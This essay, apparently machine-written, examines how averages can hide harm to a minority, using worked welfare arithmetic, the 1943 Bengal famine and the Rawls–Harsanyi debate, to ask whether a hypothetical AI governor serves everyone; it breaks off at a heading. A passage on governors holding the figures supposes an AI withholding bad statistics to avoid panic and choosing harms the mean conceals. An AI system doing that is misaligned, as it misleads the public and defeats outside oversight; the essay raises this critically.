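# Population averages and the worst-off in judging whether an AI governor serves everyone

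## What serving everyone would mean, and how an average can hide a harmed group

An AI governor is a hypothetical AI system that makes the main decisions for a society, such as what to tax, which patients to treat, and where to send food and police. No country has one, but the idea has defenders, whose case rests largely on results. A machine with more information than any ministry and no self-interest might govern better than people do. The obvious way to check would be to look at income, health, life expectancy and how satisfied people say they are.

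Even if those figures rose year after year, the governor might not be serving everyone. People can be doing better on the whole while some of them are doing terribly, and whether a figure would reveal this depends on how it was computed.

### Results as evidence

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) describes the hope that a superintelligence, a machine far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, will stay sympathetic to humanity and keep serving its interests. Sparrow, a philosopher, rejects this hope for reasons unrelated to results. He argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that people who live well only because their ruler happens to be kind are not free. If he is right, no statistic could justify an AI governor, but statistics matter to people who think good results would count for at least something.

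On LessWrong, a user called the gears to ascension (2023), in *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative*, linked to an essay against benevolent rule by AI, and the commenters disagreed about it. One pointed to current wars as evidence that people coordinate badly, and imagined an AI that prevents murder and torture and otherwise leaves everyone alone. The commenter conceded that even this AI would have to be more powerful than anyone who would prefer to murder or torture. The original poster thought that most attempts to build a benevolent ruler would produce one that wasn't benevolent.

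If that is a live risk, and nobody can settle it by inspecting the machine, then looking at what happens to people is a sensible second-best, and critics of outcome figures sometimes forget how bad the alternatives are. Anyone can read an aggregate indicator, meaning one number that summarises a whole population, and compare it with last year's figure, a neighbouring country's, or the previous human government's. Talk alone also doesn't change it. A system that writes fluently can produce any number of warm assurances about the poor without lowering infant mortality.

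Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, keeps output and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) as partial signals, which seems about right. Ruan warns that in an economy where AI does most of the thinking, output could grow while health, trust or the distribution of the gains got worse. An AI system could also become very good at satisfying wants it had itself created, so a rising satisfaction score would mean less than it appears to. Ruan adds that past certain critical thresholds, a gain on one dimension of life should not make up for a loss on another. Averaging across people, by contrast, allows gains to others to make up for any loss to one person, at a rate set by arithmetic.

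### Neglect, sacrifice and persecution

A government can fail a minority in at least three ways. It can neglect a group, as when new clinics open where most people live and the death rate in a remote hill district stays the same. It can sacrifice a group, harming it so that others gain, for example by flooding a valley to power the cities. It can also persecute a group, with harm as the goal, as when it jails the members of a sect because it wants the sect gone.

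Neglect, sacrifice and persecution call for different evidence. When a group is neglected, its own figures stay the same while everyone else's improve. When a group is sacrificed, its figures fall, and others' gains depend on that loss. Persecution doesn't have to benefit anyone, and persecutors often have reasons to keep it out of the records.

These harms also differ in how much reason a governor that tries to raise the average would have to commit them. It would have a motive to sacrifice a group whenever the gains to others add up to more than the group's loss. It would tolerate neglecting a group that takes a lot of resources to reach. It would have no motive for persecution, which would not raise the average. But if a hostile majority or a badly specified goal supplied the motive, trying to raise the average would do very little to prevent persecution, because the average would change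 so little.

### The arithmetic of dilution

We can give each person a wellbeing score from 0 to 100 for how well their life goes. Taking any average of these scores requires a large assumption, that ten points mean the same for a fisherman as for a clerk. The mean is the sum of all the scores divided by the number of people. The median is the score of the person in the middle when everyone is ranked from worst-off to best-off. The minimum is the score of the worst-off person.

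Now split the population into groups. Write $p_g$ for group $g$'s share of the population and $\Delta_g$ for the average change in its members' scores. As long as the groups keep their sizes,

$$\Delta\,\text{mean} = \sum_g p_g\,\Delta_g$$

So a harm of size $h$ to a share $p$ of the population lowers the mean by $p \times h$. If 1% of people lose 40 points each, which is a catastrophe on this scale, the mean falls by 0.4. If one person in a thousand loses that much, it falls by 0.04. Very small gains for everyone else can cancel these losses. In the first case, a gain of about 0.404 points for each of the other 99% would leave the mean unchanged.

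Sampling noise makes the harm even harder to detect. If statisticians estimate the mean from a random survey of 1,000 people, and scores typically differ from the mean by about 20 points, the standard error of their estimate is about 0.63 points. A fall of 0.4 points is well within the normal variation between surveys, so nobody looking at the series would have a reason to investigate.

None of this involves a mistake or a lie. The mean has fallen by 0.4, and the statisticians may report that perfectly honestly. (The condition about group sizes matters, though. People who die drop out of next year's mean altogether, which can push it up.)

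### Three outcomes for a million people

Take a country of 1,000,000 people and three ways that things could turn out.

| Outcome | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone has 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 990,000 people have 55; 10,000 have 10 | 54.55 | 55 | 10 |
| C | Everyone has 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |

The mean in B is 0.99 × 55 + 0.01 × 10 = 54.55. The mean ranks B first, C second and A last, while the minimum ranks C first, A second and B last.

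Moving from A to B raises the country's mean by 4.55 points, because the majority's gain of 5 points each adds 4.95 and the minority's loss of 40 points each subtracts only 0.40. Even if the minority fell to zero, B's mean would be 54.45, still comfortably the highest of the three. The size of the minority matters more, but it has to be quite large before the policy that harmed it has a lower mean than the alternatives. If the share of people at 10 grows and everyone else stays at 55, B's mean drops below C's only when that share passes 6.7%, and below A's only when it passes 11.1%.

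The median is worse than the mean for revealing a harmed group, though it is often recommended as more representative because a few billionaires can't raise it much. The median in B stays at 55 as long as fewer than half of the people are at 10, so 499,999 people could live in misery without changing it.

B may still be the right choice. Someone who values a point of wellbeing equally, whoever receives it, can argue that giving 990,000 people 5 points each does a great deal of good, and that C would deny each of them 3 of those points for the sake of a few. Maximin and prioritarian rules, which give extra weight to the worst-off, are attempts to state precisely what this reasoning leaves out. But even someone who picks B should admit that it does not serve everyone, and that readers could not tell this from a report giving only the average of 54.55.

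The snapshot also omits history, so the same final distribution can result from harm or neglect. If the 10,000 started at 50, somebody harmed them. If they were at 10 all along while the others rose from 50 to 55, they were neglected, and the mean still rose by 4.95.

### Bengal, 1943

In 1943 famine struck Bengal, then a province of British India with about 60 million people. Estimates of the death toll range from 800,000 to 3.8 million. The official Famine Inquiry Commission blamed the famine mainly on a serious shortage in the total supply of rice. In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) reanalyzed the Commission's own data and reached a different conclusion.

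He added each year's harvests to its net imports. The supply for 1943 came out about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above the supply for 1941, when there was no famine. He then made corrections, choosing assumptions that worked against his own thesis where he could. He included wheat, assumed that the population grew by 1% a year, which he considered an overestimate, and excluded the extra grain that arrived only in the last months of 1943. Grain per head in 1943 was still about 7% higher than in 1941.

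The amount of rice that certain people could get for their work had collapsed. Sen uses the term "exchange entitlement" for what a person can get by trading what he has to sell, including his labour. In Birbhum district, the price of rice in May 1943 was more than five and a half times its level in December 1941, while the daily wage of an unskilled labourer had risen by only 35%. A day's work therefore bought about 24% as much rice as before. Barbers did worse, since by that summer a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as it once had. Peasants who grew rice were partly protected because they could eat it, as were sharecroppers, who were paid a share of the crop.

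Rates of destitution followed these differences. Sen used a survey of 386 villages by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and his colleagues, which recorded each family's occupation before and after the worst of the famine. Between January 1943 and May 1944, 9.6% of fishing families became destitute. The figure was 4.6% for agricultural labourers, 3.8% for craftsmen, and 1.3% for peasant cultivators and sharecroppers. In five villages of Faridpur, a badly affected district, another survey found 52% of labourers' families destitute, compared with 29% of all families. The famine had wiped out 40% of labourers' families altogether, compared with 15% of all families.

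Most people in Calcutta, meanwhile, had food. The city's factories supplied the war, and schemes run by employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their dependants. From March 1943 buyers again paid market prices for rice in the districts, where the price then rose very sharply. Across a large area of the river country, the authorities also removed boats that could carry more than ten passengers, so that an invading Japanese army could not use them. This interfered with fishing as well as transport. These measures look a lot like sacrifice, but the labourers' case is closer to neglect. Their wages had fallen far behind the price of rice before the famine was visible, and the London memoranda that Sen quotes did not mention this gap.

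Those memoranda contain a real example of dilution. Discussing a request for wheat imports around the start of 1943, the Secretary of State for India compared a shortage of 140,000 tons of rice and 650,000 tons of millets with an Indian cereal crop of 60 to 70 million tons. The shortage was a little over 1% of the crop, and he thought it serious but, from a statistical standpoint, not catastrophic. On 18 March the Viceroy told London that India's food situation in general was much improved, though he found Bengal disquieting. Since 10 February, officers in Bengal's districts had been reporting that people were without food.

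### The dispute over Sen's figures

Sen's supply figures are the weak point in this account. Paul (2024), in *1930-1943*, describes the debate as unresolved, with Omkar Goswami, Mark Tauger and others arguing that the harvest failed in late 1942 and that there really was less food. The economist Peter Bowbrick has attacked Sen's account since 1986, arguing that Sen can be read as overstating the reliability of his data, and so how much grain Bengal probably had. Bowbrick (2026), in *Ethical and Economic Problems with Elahi’s Paper*, rejects another scholar's suggestion that the dispute is mostly about semantics. Sen himself notes that Mahalanobis and others had long criticised the official estimates of farm output. No one had data on the rice left over from earlier years, so the Commission guessed at the amount and Sen inferred it from averages of the preceding harvests.

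In the most useful reassessment, *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010), the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortage, though nobody can now establish its size. Even a normal Bengal crop of 9 million tons supplied less than 2,000 kilocalories a day per adult man or the equivalent. One minister put the 1943 crop at 6.9 million tons against a need of 9.3 million, while a leading merchant estimated the shortfall at about one million. Ó Gráda also finds little sign of the massive hoarding that Sen's explanation relies on. When the government searched the districts for hidden rice in June 1943, it found a little over 300,000 tons, almost none of it surplus. Ó Gráda thinks Bengal could have coped with the shortfall in peacetime, and he mainly blames the war cabinet in London, which would not divert ships to carry grain.

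This seriously weakens the claim that Bengal had plenty of food, and makes it less clear that the famine was confined to a few trades. Ó Gráda cites a survey in which the share of families in debt roughly doubled between 1943 and 1944 among both cultivators and labourers, and smallholders sold land on a huge scale to buy food.

The narrower point about totals holds up better. Harvest losses were proportionately worst in the west of the province, yet nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths occurred in the east. When Ó Gráda compared 24 districts, the size of the fall in farm output explained almost nothing about where people died. He reads this as support for Sen's approach in one respect, because the eastern districts normally bought part of their food from elsewhere, and in 1943 the market failed to move rice to them. The sample is small, but the result is more persuasive because it comes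 from a critic of Sen's account of the food supply.

Sen's account requires only a small shift in who ate the grain. If Bengal's total supply stayed fixed and one person in ten lost half of their grain, the other nine would need to eat only 5.6% more each for the average to stay the same. If the critics are right and the total fell by a tenth, equal shares would have meant a hungry and dangerous year for everybody, because most people were already close to subsistence. In either case, an official could not have learned from the total that fishermen would become destitute at seven times the rate of peasants.

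### When the governor keeps the figures

The officials of 1943 collected figures, acted on them and decided which ones to publish. An AI governor might do all three within a single system, and each task makes the problem of averages worse.

A governor that aims to raise the mean can end up choosing the harm that the mean hides. In the three-outcome example, it will choose B despite what happens to the 10,000 people at the bottom, and it would still prefer B to A if the majority gained only half a point each. A human cabinet can reason this way too, but it rarely pursues one number so consistently.

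Even a ruler who means well may have reason not to publish bad figures. In February 1943, when a Bengal minister announced the gap between the crop and the province's needs, the price of rice jumped. H. S. Suhrawardy, who took charge of civilian food supplies that spring, promised full statistics that would prove there was enough. After the June search he admitted that he had no statistics, and that most places had reported a deficit. According to Ó Gráda, he defended himself by saying that insisting on shortage would only have spread panic and encouraged hoarding. He may have believed this, and a benevolent AI could reach the same conclusion. A reassuring figure from a governor that reasons this way is poor evidence of how people are faring.

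Sparrow borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that power is compatible with freedom only where people can effectively contest its decisions. Contesting a decision usually takes information that the decision-maker did not supply. In Bengal, despite wartime censorship, some of this information came from district officers, an opposition in the assembly and, belatedly, the newspapers, whose part in preventing famines Sen later stressed. Sen himself had to go outside the official statistics for evidence on wages in Birbhum. The Famine Inquiry Commission had published no monthly series, so he took the figures from the log books of a local farm and a dairy.

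## Measures that give extra weight to the worst-off

In outcome B, small gains for 990,000 people outweighed a disaster for 10,000, because a mean gives a point of wellbeing the same value whoever receives it. Economists and philosophers have devised many other social welfare functions, which are rules that turn everyone's wellbeing scores into one ranking of outcomes. Most of them give extra weight to people at the bottom. The amount of extra weight is a choice, and it can determine whether B ranks first or last.

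### Sums, minimums and products

Write $s_i$ for the score of person $i$ and $n$ for the number of people. The utilitarian rule adds the scores up:

$$W_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

As long as the population stays the same size, the sum gives the same ranking as the mean: B (99% at 55, 1% at 10), then C (everyone at 52), then A (everyone at 50).

Maximin ranks outcomes by the score of the worst-off person:

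$$W_{\min} = \min_i s_i$$

The minimum depends entirely on one person, which makes it unreliable for finding a harmed group, even though it puts C first and B last. If a rescue programme in B lifted 9,999 of the 10,000 from 10 to 55 and missed one, the minimum would still be 10. The problem is worse in a real country. Among a million people, somebody is always dying in pain, whatever the government does, so the minimum would be close to zero under almost any policy.

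Leximin counts the rescue programme as an improvement. It orders people from worst-off to best-off in each outcome and compares the two at the bottom. If their scores are equal, it compares the next pair, and so on until a pair differs. The lowest score is 10 both before and after the rescue, but the second-lowest rises from 10 to 55. A, B and C have no ties at the bottom, so leximin ranks them exactly as maximin does.

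The Nash product takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, who used it to analyse bargaining. It multiplies people's gains over a benchmark $b$:

$$W_{\text{Nash}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - b)$$

With a benchmark of 0, a 10% rise for someone at 10 counts as much as a 10% rise for someone at 55. The product of a million numbers is unwieldy, but its $n$th root (the geometric mean) gives the same ranking, with A at 50, B at 54.07 and C at 52. B still comes first, and the minority's score would have to fall from 10 to about 0.2 before C overtook it. The rule can seem harsher on outcomes like B than it is, because a single score of zero makes the whole product zero. The ranking also depends heavily on the benchmark. With a benchmark of 10, B's product is zero and B comes last.

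### Floors and worst fractions

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether people have enough, and that equality matters only so far as it helps with that. The simplest measure in this spirit counts the people below some floor $f$, and ranks outcomes by how few there are:

$$W_f = -\,\#\{i : s_i < f\}$$

| Floor | Below it in A | Below it in B | Below it in C | Ranking |
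|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All tie |
| 20 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | A and C tie, then B |
| 51 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0 | C, B, A |
| 53 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | B, then A and C tie |

With a floor of 20, the count reveals the harmed group and its exact size, which no other measure here does. But raising the floor to 53 makes B look very successful at reducing deprivation.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What’s Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, retell an example of Frankfurt's that shows the appeal of thresholds. Ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, and there are forty units. Equal shares of four units would kill all ten, while five units each for eight people would save eight. Counting heads gives the sensible answer. Maximin gives a terrible one if the scores are units of food, since a minimum of four is higher than a minimum of zero. (If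 the scores are years of life, somebody dies either way, so maximin gives a tie and leximin breaks it in favour of saving eight.)

A headcount doesn't measure how far below the floor people are. If the 10,000 people in B fell from 10 to 0, the count at a floor of 20 would stay the same. An official could also improve the count most easily by helping those just under the floor. Adding up the shortfalls is better because the total reflects how far people are below the floor. B's total shortfall from a floor of 20 is 100,000 points, and it would double if those 10,000 people fell to 0.

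Another option is the average score of the worst-off share $q$ of the population, such as the bottom tenth. In B this works out, for any $q$ of at least 1%, as

$$W_q(B) = 55 - \frac{0.45}{q}$$

In B, the worst 1% average 10, but the worst tenth average 50.5, which is above the 50 of A. An annual report that followed the poorest tenth would therefore show a modest improvement from A to B, although one in ten of those people had been ruined. B overtakes A once the fraction passes 9% and overtakes C once it passes 15%. The bottom fifth, which is often used in income statistics, averages 52.75 in B, so this measure ranks B first, as the mean does. Looking at the bottom of the distribution helps only if the fraction is about as small as the group that someone might be harming, and nobody knows that group's size in advance.

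### One dial from the average to the minimum

In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a family of functions that runs from the plain average to maximin. Zambrano (2025), in *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment*, sets out the general form, which transforms each person's score with an increasing function and adds up the results. A straight line gives the utilitarian rule. A function that flattens out as scores rise gives the prioritarian rule, under which each extra point counts for less the better off its recipient is. Atkinson's version uses a power function, whose steepness depends on the inequality aversion $\varepsilon$.

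The raw totals mean little to a reader, so economists convert them into the equally distributed equivalent, the score which, if everyone had it, would be judged as good as the actual distribution:

$$E_\varepsilon = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}} \qquad (\varepsilon \neq 1)$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, so it ranks outcomes like the Nash product with a benchmark of 0. In A and C, where everyone has the same score, the equivalent is simply 50 and 52. For B at $\varepsilon = 2$,

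$$E_2 = \left(\frac{0.99}{55} + \frac{0.01}{10}\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.019} \approx 52.6$$

| ε | Equivalent score of B | Value of a small gain at 10, relative to one at 55 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.55 | 1 | B, C, A |
| 1 | 54.1 | 5.5 | B, C, A |
| 2 | 52.6 | about 30 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 48.4 | about 166 | C, A, B |
| very large | approaches 10 | no limit | C, A, B |

B drops below C at an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.2 and below A at about 2.7. Even a seemingly strong egalitarian, who values a small gain for a person at 10 thirty times as much as the same gain for a person at 55, would still rank B first. Zambrano points to a method for choosing the function by asking which trade-offs between people an evaluator would accept. That seems better than picking a value of $\varepsilon$ because it is round, but reasonable people will accept different trade-offs, and a government can report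 whichever value suits it.

This formula also dilutes harm to a small group, though less than the average does. If the ruined group in B numbered 1,000 instead of 10,000, the equivalent at $\varepsilon = 3$ would be 54.2, and B would stay ahead of C until $\varepsilon$ was between 4 and 5. A value of $\varepsilon$ high enough to rank B below C when one person in a hundred is ruined can be too low to do so when the same harm falls on one in a thousand.

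The scale also needs a meaningful zero. Adding 100 to every score, so that the scale runs from 100 to 200, changes nobody's life, but at $\varepsilon = 3$ B now comes first, with an equivalent of about 154.2 against 152 for C. This happens because the weights depend on ratios between scores, and 110 is a much larger fraction of 155 than 10 is of 55. The choice of zero matters a great deal for satisfaction scores but little for income, where zero means no income.

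Uncertainty adds a further problem, because two measures that rank known distributions identically can disagree when the outcome is unknown. Zambrano imagines an evaluator choosing between two policies who thinks a good state of the world is twice as likely as a bad one. The first policy gives three people incomes of 4, 6 and 5 in the good state and 2 each in the bad state. The second gives them 3, 8 and 10 in the good state and 1 each in the bad state. If the evaluator takes the geometric mean within each state and then averages across the states, the second policy scores higher, 4.48 to 3.95. If the evaluator averages the logarithms of incomes instead, which ranks known distributions identically, the first policy scores higher, 1.29 to 1.22. Zambrano attributes the reversal to the logarithms, which introduce an aversion to risk that the evaluator never had. An AI governor would make nearly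 all its decisions under uncertainty, so outsiders could not reproduce its choices from its published value of $\varepsilon$ alone.

### Rawls's case for the least advantaged

The best-known argument for putting the worst-off first comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971), Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew which place in it they would occupy, a situation he calls the original position. Part of his answer is the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged. It applies after basic liberties are secure, and alongside fair access to jobs and offices.

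Rawls's example is the gap in life prospects between people born into an entrepreneurial class and those born into a class of unskilled labourers. The gap is permissible only if narrowing it would make the labourers' prospects even worse. Narrowing it might do so if high rewards encouraged innovation that eventually raised wages. Rawls doesn't claim to know how often this is true.

He also sorts arrangements into three grades rather than only ranking them. A scheme is perfectly just when no change to the prospects of the better-off could help the worst-off more. It is just, though not the best, when the advantages of the better-off help the worst-off but larger advantages would help them more. It is unjust when the worst-off would gain if the others had less. B's grade therefore depends on where the majority's extra points came from. If taking some of them back would raise the people at 10,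 B is unjust however high its mean is.

Rawls expected conflicts between the interests of the worst-off and those of the middle to be rare in a just society. He thought that what raises the prospects of the lowest group will often raise those of everyone between them and the best-off, which he called chain connection. He also thought that when the better-off stand to gain a lot, there will surely be some way to pass part of the gain to those below them. He included leximin in his theory, as the lexical difference principle, but for the same reasons doubted that anyone would need it. These are guesses about how societies work, and they could be less reliable in an economy where AI does most of the work. If the people at the top no longer needed unskilled labour, their gains would have one less way of reaching the worst-off.

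Rawls avoided calling his principle of fairness "maximin" because economists already used that name for a rule about gambling when you don't know the odds, which is to choose the option whose worst result is best. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insists that the two are very different and sets out to defend his principle without relying on the rule.

The argument from gambling doesn't fully support the difference principle. The maximin rule makes most sense when only one option has a worst result that people could live with. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* explains, that condition fails when the alternative is a mixed view, which protects basic liberties and opportunities and guarantees an adequate social minimum. People could also accept ending up at the bottom under the mixed view, so caution alone gives them no reason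 to insist on the difference principle.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment before Rawls and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) asks us to choose between societies as if we had the same chance, $1/n$, of being each person in them. A rational chooser would then maximize expected utility by picking the society with the highest average. B gives a 99% chance of 55 and a 1% chance of 10, for an expected value of 54.55, which is higher than a certain 52. Harsanyi argues that choosing by maximin amounts to acting as if you were nearly certain to be the worst-off person, and he sees no rational justification for that.

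He also gives an everyday example. You have a dull, badly paid job in New York and an offer of an excellent one in Chicago, but taking it means flying there, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are a poor job if you stay and death if you go, so it requires you to stay however safe the flight is, and by the same logic you could never cross a street.

The objection to maximin, applied to a society, is that it lets a tiny loss to one person outweigh large gains to everyone else. Suppose 999,999 people could have 90 while one person had 49.9. Maximin ranks this below A, where everyone has 50. Atkinson's formula gives the same ranking only if $\varepsilon$ is at least about 6,900.

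Harsanyi's examples are more concrete, but some work better than others. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and could gain only a few months. Harsanyi thinks the difference principle requires treating the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But that identifies the worst-off by their condition before treatment. Maximin compares outcomes, and whichever patient goes without the drug dies now. If only the remaining years of life count, the worst outcome is the same either way, and leximin requires treating the patient who would recover.

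His other cases are harder to answer. In one, society has spare resources that it can't divide. It can either teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for it, or give a person with a severe intellectual disability training that would bring only a trivial improvement. In a more extreme version, a very expensive treatment would help one disabled person very slightly, but paying for it would deny a higher education to some of the most able students. The disabled person is worst-off either way, so maximin requires the training in the first case and the treatment in the second.

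Rawls replied in 1974 that his principle is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for designing institutions and not for deciding how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi called this a singularly inept defence. He argued that a national health service also has to decide whether scarce staff should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that this decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked at what number of people the moral principles are supposed to change.

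Harsanyi is right that size alone can't make the difference. A better answer for Rawls is that a society can usually compensate people through taxes and benefits even when it can't split a particular dose or school place. Judging each allocation separately ignores this. The answer is only partial, because money can't compensate a patient who dies for lack of treatment. It also suits human institutions better than an AI governor, which might both write the tax code and choose the patients, leaving no obvious point at which Rawls's principle stopped applying.

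Harsanyi reports another of Rawls's arguments, that passing over someone because others would benefit more treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi replies that using a person means using their body or abilities, which is different from declining to give them resources they had no prior claim to. This reply is fair within limits, but it justifies withholding benefits better than it justifies imposing losses. It applies if the 10,000 people in B were at 10 all along, but it is a much weaker defense if a governor took 40 points from each of them so that others could gain 5.

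He also concedes that maximin can serve as a practical approximation in areas such as income tax, because it doesn't require detailed comparisons of utility between people. If a maximin study recommended a top tax rate of 50%, he would take 50% as an upper limit and expect the true best rate to be a little lower.

### Priority without equality

Prioritarianism lies between Harsanyi's average and maximin. It holds that a benefit counts for more the worse off the person who receives it. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who developed the view in the 1990s, wanted to separate concern for the badly off from concern about gaps between people. He compared being badly off to being at a high altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a person at 10 has a strong claim because life at 10 is bad, whatever other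 people have.

Parfit used this to avoid what he called the levelling-down objection. Suppose a disaster in B brought the 990,000 people at 55 down to 10. Everyone would now be equal, and nobody would be better off. A person who values equality for its own sake must say the result is better in at least one respect. Hertweck and colleagues call this implication remarkably unpalatable. They note that some philosophers accept it anyway, including G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, who treat equality as the best account of justice but allow that other values can outweigh it.

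Prioritarians avoid this difficulty. On their view the majority's losses matter and nobody gains, so the disaster is simply bad, and the equally distributed equivalent falls to 10. Leximin also ranks the outcome as worse. Maximin ranks the two outcomes as equal, since the minimum is 10 before and after. A governor that followed only maximin would have no reason to prevent the ruin of 990,000 people as long as they ended up no worse off than the poorest already were.

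The priority view gives more weight to the worse-off but doesn't specify how much more, which some philosophers find arbitrary. It also still adds up benefits across people, so enough small benefits to comfortable people can outweigh the ruin of one person, whatever finite value of $\varepsilon$ is chosen. Those who think some harms are beyond compensation need a floor or a right, which no choice of weights can provide.

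### The axioms behind leximin

Economists have also listed conditions that any acceptable rule should meet and worked out which rules meet them. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for engineers who automate the sharing of power, roads and network capacity. The starting point is a theorem by Kenneth Arrow about rules that use only each person's own ranking of the options, without comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. When there are at least three options, no such rule can do all of the following: produce a consistent ranking for every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options without regard to the others, and avoid making one person a dictator.

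Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result depends on the ban on comparing people's well-being. If we can say that one person is worse off than another, maximin and leximin become possible. The economist Peter Hammond supplied the main condition that singles out leximin. It applies when one person is worse off than another under both of two policies, the two people disagree about which policy is better for them, and nobody else is affected. Society should then side with the worse-off person. This condition leads to leximin when combined with equal treatment of everyone, a requirement that gains which hurt nobody count as improvements, and Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options not depend on other options.

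Hammond's condition puts no limit on how much one person may lose for a tiny gain to someone worse off. Suppose one person is at 10 and 999,999 people are at 55. Raising the worst-off person by a ten-millionth of a point while lowering one other person from 55 to 15 is acceptable under the condition, because the worst-off person is still the worse off of the two. Repeating this with each of the others in turn raises one person from 10 to about 10.1 and lowers everyone else to 15. Each step is acceptable, so the whole sequence must be acceptable under any consistent ranking that satisfies the condition. This is Harsanyi's objection again, and it already applies in the two-person case.

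The available rules also depend on which comparisons the data support, as Hall and colleagues explain. If officials know who is worse off than whom but not by how much, Hall and colleagues' conditions leave only rules based on a single position in the ranking, such as the median or the minimum, and adding an equity requirement leaves only the minimum. If officials can compare gains across people but not levels, the result is a weighted sum. If they can compare neither, they can still use a Nash product with an agreed benchmark. If they can compare both, they may combine the average with a penalty for inequality. One such combination puts a weight $\gamma$ on the minimum and $1-\gamma$ on the mean. In the three-outcome example, a 6% weight on the minimum is enough to put C ahead of B.

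The choice of measure affects who gets served even in small systems. Hall and colleagues simulated a transmitter that sends video to three users over channels of varying quality. The utilitarian controller gave its whole power budget to the users who could turn it into picture quality most efficiently and left none for the others. The Nash controller gave everyone equal power until one user had all they needed. The maximin controller aimed for equal picture quality, however much power that wasted. Under the utilitarian rule, a user with a poor connection did badly for reasons outside their control, rather like a remote district that is expensive to reach.

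### A person or a group

Much of the formal work above treats the worst-off as one individual, but Rawls judges a society by the prospects of representative people, such as the typical unskilled worker. He measures those prospects with an index of what he calls primary goods (rights, opportunities, income and so on). Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that his principle gives priority to the total or average benefits of the least advantaged group, which includes more than the very worst-off.

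The group reading answers part of Harsanyi's objection, since one person's trivial loss can no longer outweigh everyone else's gains. But it also brings back averaging, this time within the group. Suppose the least advantaged group in the three-outcome example is a class of 100,000 unskilled workers that includes all 10,000 ruined people. The group's average in B is 50.5, so B counts as better than A for the least advantaged. If the ruined people are instead a religious sect with members in every class, their losses lower the lowest class's average even less.

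There may be no principled way to draw the boundary of the worst-off group. Tungodden and Vallentyne show that several plausible definitions of the group reduce to something close to leximin if the resulting preferences must never form a cycle. A government that uses broad groups therefore has to defend its boundaries on other grounds, and it will know in advance which boundaries make its record look better.

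Both readings also ignore who has which score. Suppose that in B the 10,000 people at 10 changed places with 10,000 people at 55. The second group would lose 45 points each, but every measure described so far would stay the same, because each depends only on the list of scores. Economists call this anonymity and usually count it as a virtue, since it rules out favouritism. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that Rawls and his utilitarian opponents are both insensitive to whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been. He argues that an arrangement is justified to each person only if its justification takes this into account. Measurement would therefore have to follow the same people over time, because a series of annual snapshots can't distinguish a stable minority in misery from a new set of victims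 every year.

### One round or a whole life

The verdict also depends on the period over which scores are added up. In *Fairness and Aggregation*, Paseau and Saunders (2015) observe that distributions that are fair individually can be unfair in aggregate, and that two unfair ones can offset each other.

Hall and colleagues give an example with two people and a task that comes up twice. Each time, a controller can give the whole task to one person, who bears a burden of 10 while the other bears none, or split it so that each bears 8. Maximin applied to each round separately favors splitting, because a worst burden of 8 is better than a worst burden of 10. Each person then bears 16 in total, but would have borne only 10 if they had taken turns, so applying maximin one round at a time leaves both worse off.

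Flipping a coin in each round would also give each person an expected cost of 10 over the year, but half the time the same person would lose both flips and bear 20. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether fairness concerns people's chances or what actually happens to them, and maximin alone doesn't settle that question.

This is often a good argument for judging whole lives. Medical students and new parents go through hard years that few people consider unjust. But later gains can't make up for some losses. A person who starves in March gains nothing from plentiful food in December. Judging whole lives also lets a government excuse present hardship by promising to make up for it later.

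Another simulation in *Welfarist Control Design* shows how such a promise can fail without any bad faith. A controller shares out grid electricity among households with batteries to minimise the largest total cost that any household bears over the planning period. Its plan gave one household no grid electricity in the first few steps and compensated it later. Controllers of this kind carry out only the first step of a plan and then make a new one. Hall and colleagues warn that the household might therefore never receive any electricity, because each new plan can postpone the compensation again.

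They also cut the capacity of a power line and compared the rules. The household with the most to lose had a larger cost increase under maximin than under the utilitarian rule, and total costs were 13% higher. This is a single simulated grid, so the numbers may not carry over. But it shows that building maximin into a system's objective doesn't guarantee a better result for the worst-off, so someone has to measure what they received.

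### What people choose

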